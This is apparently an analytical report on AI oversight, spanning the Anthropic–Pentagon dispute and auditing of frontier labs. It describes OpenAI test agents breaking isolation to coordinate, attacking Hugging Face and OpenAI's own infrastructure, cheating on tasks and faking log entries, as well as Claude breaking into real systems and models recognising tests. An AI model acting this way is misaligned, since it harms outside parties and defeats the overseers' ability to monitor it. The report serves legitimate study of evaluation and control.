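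Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse.

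Outside testing could help with the first of these arguments, because an evaluator can measure how often a model picks the wrong target. The second argument is about purpose, and no test can settle whether a state should be able to build a detailed picture of every citizen from data it holds legally. A clause allowing all lawful uses leaves that question to legislators and to whoever checks that the agencies obey the law.

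On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to guard against sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

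### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic couldn't do this, the Pentagon argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

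On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

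Some of the difference comes from how far each court was willing to question the military. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. The appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "black box".

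The laboratory tests of auditing methods partly support the judges' technical worry, because the AI investigator often missed hidden behaviours. The Pentagon's tests before deployment might also miss a hidden fault, but that is true of every supplier's model, and the Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black box. The Pentagon's distrust of the company set Anthropic apart, and testing the model could neither confirm nor remove that distrust.

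The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were good. Lin also said that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

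### Oversight that disappears after the sale

If a contract allows all lawful uses, someone outside the agency has to check that the uses are lawful. Two of the US bodies that did such checks lost most of their capacity in early 2025.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member. The staff could continue some work, but the board could no longer vote to open an investigation or issue a report in its own name.

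In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints about the department. The department argued that the office and two similar ones had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue to carry out the duties the law requires. It can formally keep that promise while leaving the office far too few people to investigate many complaints.

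A supplier that signed a contract in 2024 could reasonably have counted both US bodies as safeguards. Within about a year they were much weaker, although the software had not changed. The government removed the people overseeing it, much as DeepMind could close its own review panel. Even at full strength, neither body could order a halt.

The supplier can notice such a change without a security clearance, because it is usually public whether a board has a quorum, how many staff an office has and when it last published a report. A contract could make permission for the most sensitive uses depend on these facts, so that the permission lapses if the board stops functioning. The customer would then have to restore the oversight or renegotiate. The Pentagon would presumably resist such a clause as it resisted Anthropic's limits, but it would at least leave decisions about individual operations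 to the military.

### Countries with few evaluators

The US still has courts that can examine the Pentagon's reasons and many people who can test an AI model, but other customers may have neither. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. None concerned military systems, but the study shows how hard it can be to find a capable local evaluator.

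Adan and colleagues asked who decided what each project would test, and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access it needed. African teams that designed the tests but depended on others for these resources had partial independence at most. Only two projects, one from Uganda and one from South Africa, had a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

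Governments' joint tests followed a similar pattern. Ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes took part in three exercises in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, designed new tests for fraud and phishing in the last exercise, but the published reports do not show it running a model in any of the three. They do not show Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The reports may be incomplete, and either country may have chosen its role.

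Money for computers may not be the main obstacle. One of the Ugandan project's studies needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, and a foetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona ran its whole evaluation on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans for the ultrasound study, but no African institution designed it or analysed the results. All twelve projects depended on funding or access that would run out, and none reported access to a company's private model before release.

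The shortage matters for surveillance because errors depend on language. In the last joint exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Decoder cites an Associated Press report that mistranslation is one source of error in the Israeli military's AI systems. A supplier of call-monitoring software may therefore need evaluators who speak the language of the people under surveillance, and such evaluators may be hard to find. The supplier of a system like the one that monitored phones in Mali can't assume that any local body could test it, let alone halt it.

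Suppliers could pay for local evaluators, but evaluators who depend on a supplier's credits can lose them after an unwelcome report. Adan and colleagues recommend funding that lasts several years and lets evaluators choose what they test. A common fund, like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, could provide this.

### When leaving is a real sanction

Before a sale, a supplier can test its model and find out which oversight bodies the customer answers to. After the sale, if the supplier runs the service itself, it can see which products the customer uses, how much and where. It can only rely on the customer's promises about what the products are used for, whether a person checks the output before acting on it, and what happens on the customer's own machines. An outside evaluator working inside the supplier would have the same limits, because the supplier doesn't hold this information.

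A promise is more reliable if breaking it brings a larger penalty, and a supplier's main penalty is to withdraw the service. By the deterrence formula from treaty inspections, the customer keeps its promise if its chance of escaping detection is below sanction / (sanction + gain). Suppose, with invented figures, that the forbidden use is worth 4 to the customer, and that it loses 1 for each month without the service. If it needs six months to replace the supplier, the sanction is 6 and the threshold is 60%, so the supplier can miss up to 60% of violations. If a rival can take over in two weeks, the sanction is 0.5 and the threshold is 11%. The supplier, which can see very little, would then have to detect almost nine violations in ten.

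The Israeli ministry seems to have been closer to the second case, since it already used other clouds. The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was set to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October 2026, more than six months after Trump's order. The lawsuits may have slowed the move. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had, so the Pentagon could expect to find a replacement without the same limits.

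The supplier also has to be able to withdraw. Microsoft could disable a service that ran on its own machines, but Anthropic could not have switched off a model already on the Pentagon's systems and could only have refused to provide the next version. A government may be able to compel a company to keep supplying it, as Hegseth threatened to do, or punish it for refusing. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Some other suppliers may therefore decide not to ask for limits.

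A supplier's threat to leave is most credible when it runs the service itself, the customer can't replace the service quickly, and rivals insist on the same limits. If any of these conditions is missing, the supplier has the most leverage before the sale, when it can still refuse with little harm to anyone who depends on the system. If the customer is also unaccountable, the supplier shouldn't count on correcting a mistake later.

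## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them, often long before anyone else can. Customers can refuse to buy a model they don't trust, but refusing doesn't protect against harm the model does from inside the company that built it.

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have wanted clues about how OpenAI scored the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend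 to release, so an auditor who examined only released models would have missed it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model comes too late. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could run without permission inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

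A developer can therefore be a high-risk setting even if it sells nothing to police forces or armies. The harm may fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and nobody can hold a company accountable for an internal use they have never heard of. In August 2026, for example, the public learned from Anthropic's own disclosure that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic revealed in the same document an internal model it has no plans to release.

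### What the auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company can support. The levels differ mainly in how much of the company's information the auditor has to accept without verifying it.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit covers | Feasible now? |
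|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Mainly a particular system | Yes, the best of current practice |
| 2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Less still | All relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| 4 | Very little, since the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | As level 3 | No |

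Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for all developers of advanced models. At that level, even an honest, skilled auditor can reach the wrong conclusion because the company left something out.

They want auditors to examine whole organisations because a test of one part can mislead. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company runs it elsewhere without filters, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats. An organisation's auditor would also ask who can copy the model, how the company protects it from theft and who decides whether it is safe to use.

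They also want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them fails, because a company can change its model, the software around it or its monitoring within days of an audit. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated checks would monitor the parts that change fastest.

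### A low risk that rests on limited abilities

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and its conclusions have become more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's updated review anticipated changes to the public version of the report, so its criticism seems to have improved the evidence.

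Anthropic's next assessment, published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". In support of this rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting against it unnoticed, and that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report also argues that if a model did misbehave, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered.

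Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

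A reader who knows only that METR agreed with Anthropic could draw the wrong conclusion about the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if both are true. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a more capable successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other figures stay the same, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though the company's training and safeguards are no worse.

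METR's conclusion therefore supports using models with about the same abilities as those it considered. For a much more capable model, Anthropic would need new evidence about alignment or safeguards, since METR found the existing evidence on these weak. The report lists a sudden change in abilities as a limitation. A company's rules could address this by ending the clearance once a model passes a stated level of ability.

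An outside evaluator would also have to notice in time that a clearance has lapsed. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A warning that takes almost four months can't stop a company from relying on a lapsed clearance until then, and models' abilities may change even more in that time if AI speeds up AI research.

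The October review was also based on limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call it relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say the company's feedback did not change their conclusions. Readers can give METR some credit for publishing such a critical review under those terms. But if a company can veto publication, the absence of a harsher review is no reassurance, because the public might never see one.

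### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced terms that no longer include a veto for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a team from METR "employee-like access". OpenAI followed a month later with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which develops tools for examining AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

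| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people on site | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who decides on a release | Anthropic | OpenAI |

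METR's policy is to take no payment for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to reconcile with embedding evaluators in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

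OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine training, testing and use inside the company for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well they capture deception. The review could be valuable even if Transluce finds no fault in a model, because it might show that a test OpenAI relies on misses the behaviour it is meant to detect.

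Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. He finds it plausible that the pilot meets the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate pledge in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

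### Why the companies want confidentiality

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help people misuse its models and some is commercially sensitive, such as how it trains them and how much computing power it uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should remain confidential and that outsiders would often need an expert to interpret them. An evaluator who can read everything and publish a conclusion is meant to solve both problems.

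Outside evaluation fails if the company can redact the facts that the evaluator's conclusion depends on. METR therefore states at the top of each report whether the company redacted anything important to METR's findings. It had the right to disclose such redactions in the November review of Anthropic's report. Apollo Research similarly insisted on being able to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers still can't see the missing facts, but these disclosures let them judge how far to trust the conclusion.

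Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Unlike the public, a regulator could then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing fact.

Preparing for an outside evaluation can uncover problems before the evaluators have written anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, then found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

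Anthropic next searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how much a search misses. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and the known cases are probably easier to find than most.

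### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI company so far examined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 and published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the other one, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This question produced a useful answer, though asking it could look like an attempt to shift the blame. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited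 in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI also chose the dates, which excluded unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough. These questions matter most to someone deciding whether OpenAI should run similar agents again. The report is good evidence about what happened in July but provides little evidence about whether it could happen again.

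The investigators also could not question the main model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would act in a similar situation. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's own proposals, a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

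The investigators did get some of this. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts, about 1,300 in all.

To check whether the new set was complete, they then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each sender's transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, though some individual transcripts had gaps. Other auditors could copy this method, since a company that wanted to hide records from it would have to alter both the messages and the transcripts consistently.

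OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property.

### How independent the investigators were

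OpenAI paid nothing for the investigation but gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of computing, without which they couldn't have analysed so many transcripts in six days. Under METR's policy, the company pays no fee, but it still chooses which evaluators to invite, whereas the plants in the Gujarat reform could not choose their auditors.

METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this concern influenced judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An unpaid evaluator can face some of the same pressure as a paid one, because it needs the company's permission to continue its work.

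Gyges (2026) is harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. He also objects to the comparison Anthropic's Dario Amodei made with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's October review was much more critical than his doubts about its independence would suggest.

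On the 0-to-3 scale proposed by Ghanem and Al-Bander, METR would score a 2 for control of the auditor because it is a separate organisation. It probably can't score a 3, because the company invites it and it has no enforceable right of access. At Anthropic, the invitation could come from a body slightly further from management. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose its directors, may request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so by August 2026.

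The Hugging Face investigation would score lower on the other two parts of the scale. The transcripts came from OpenAI's records, which normally earn a 1 because the AI agents can't alter them. In this case the agents faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, to read the transcripts. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators spot-checked its work but had to defer to it substantially, and say they could not rule out that it had lied.

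Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning about auditors that share a model applies here, and they also give a formula for the share of faults that such auditors miss. Suppose every reviewer built on the same model misses a share c of faults, and each has a chance q of missing any other fault. Then k reviewers together miss

c + (1 − c) × q^k

of all faults. If c is 20% and q is 50% (illustrative figures), one reviewer misses 60% and five miss 22.5%, but no number of them can miss less than 20%. A person who repeats an important check has a different set of blind spots. So does a model from another company, to a lesser extent, although OpenAI might not have wanted its transcripts sent to a competitor.

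Because the weakest part decides the overall grade, the investigation would probably get 0. That seems too harsh as a judgment of its quality, but Ghanem and Al-Bander say their scale measures independence, not whether the findings are correct. They also want auditors to state what each key record covers, what it leaves out, and why. The Hugging Face report does this in unusual detail. The low grade is a reason to want a second investigation that uses an outside model or has more people read the transcripts.

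### What the law requires

No US law required OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable models report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that it defines these narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so the law did not require a report, even though the company was real.

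The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, would require audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. But if the companies can still choose their auditors and set the questions, the required audits could produce more reports like the one on Hugging Face and leave unanswered the questions that OpenAI kept out of scope.

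*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the US created for accounting after Enron. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could hold auditors accountable, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. This would address auditors who are careless or too deferential to the companies they audit, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to halt a model that a company is already using internally.

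Governments also have some influence as customers. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits when they buy advanced AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. A hospital or defence ministry could then refuse to buy a model whose audit had expired, or to buy from a developer that would not let auditors examine how it uses its models internally, which no test of the finished model can cover.
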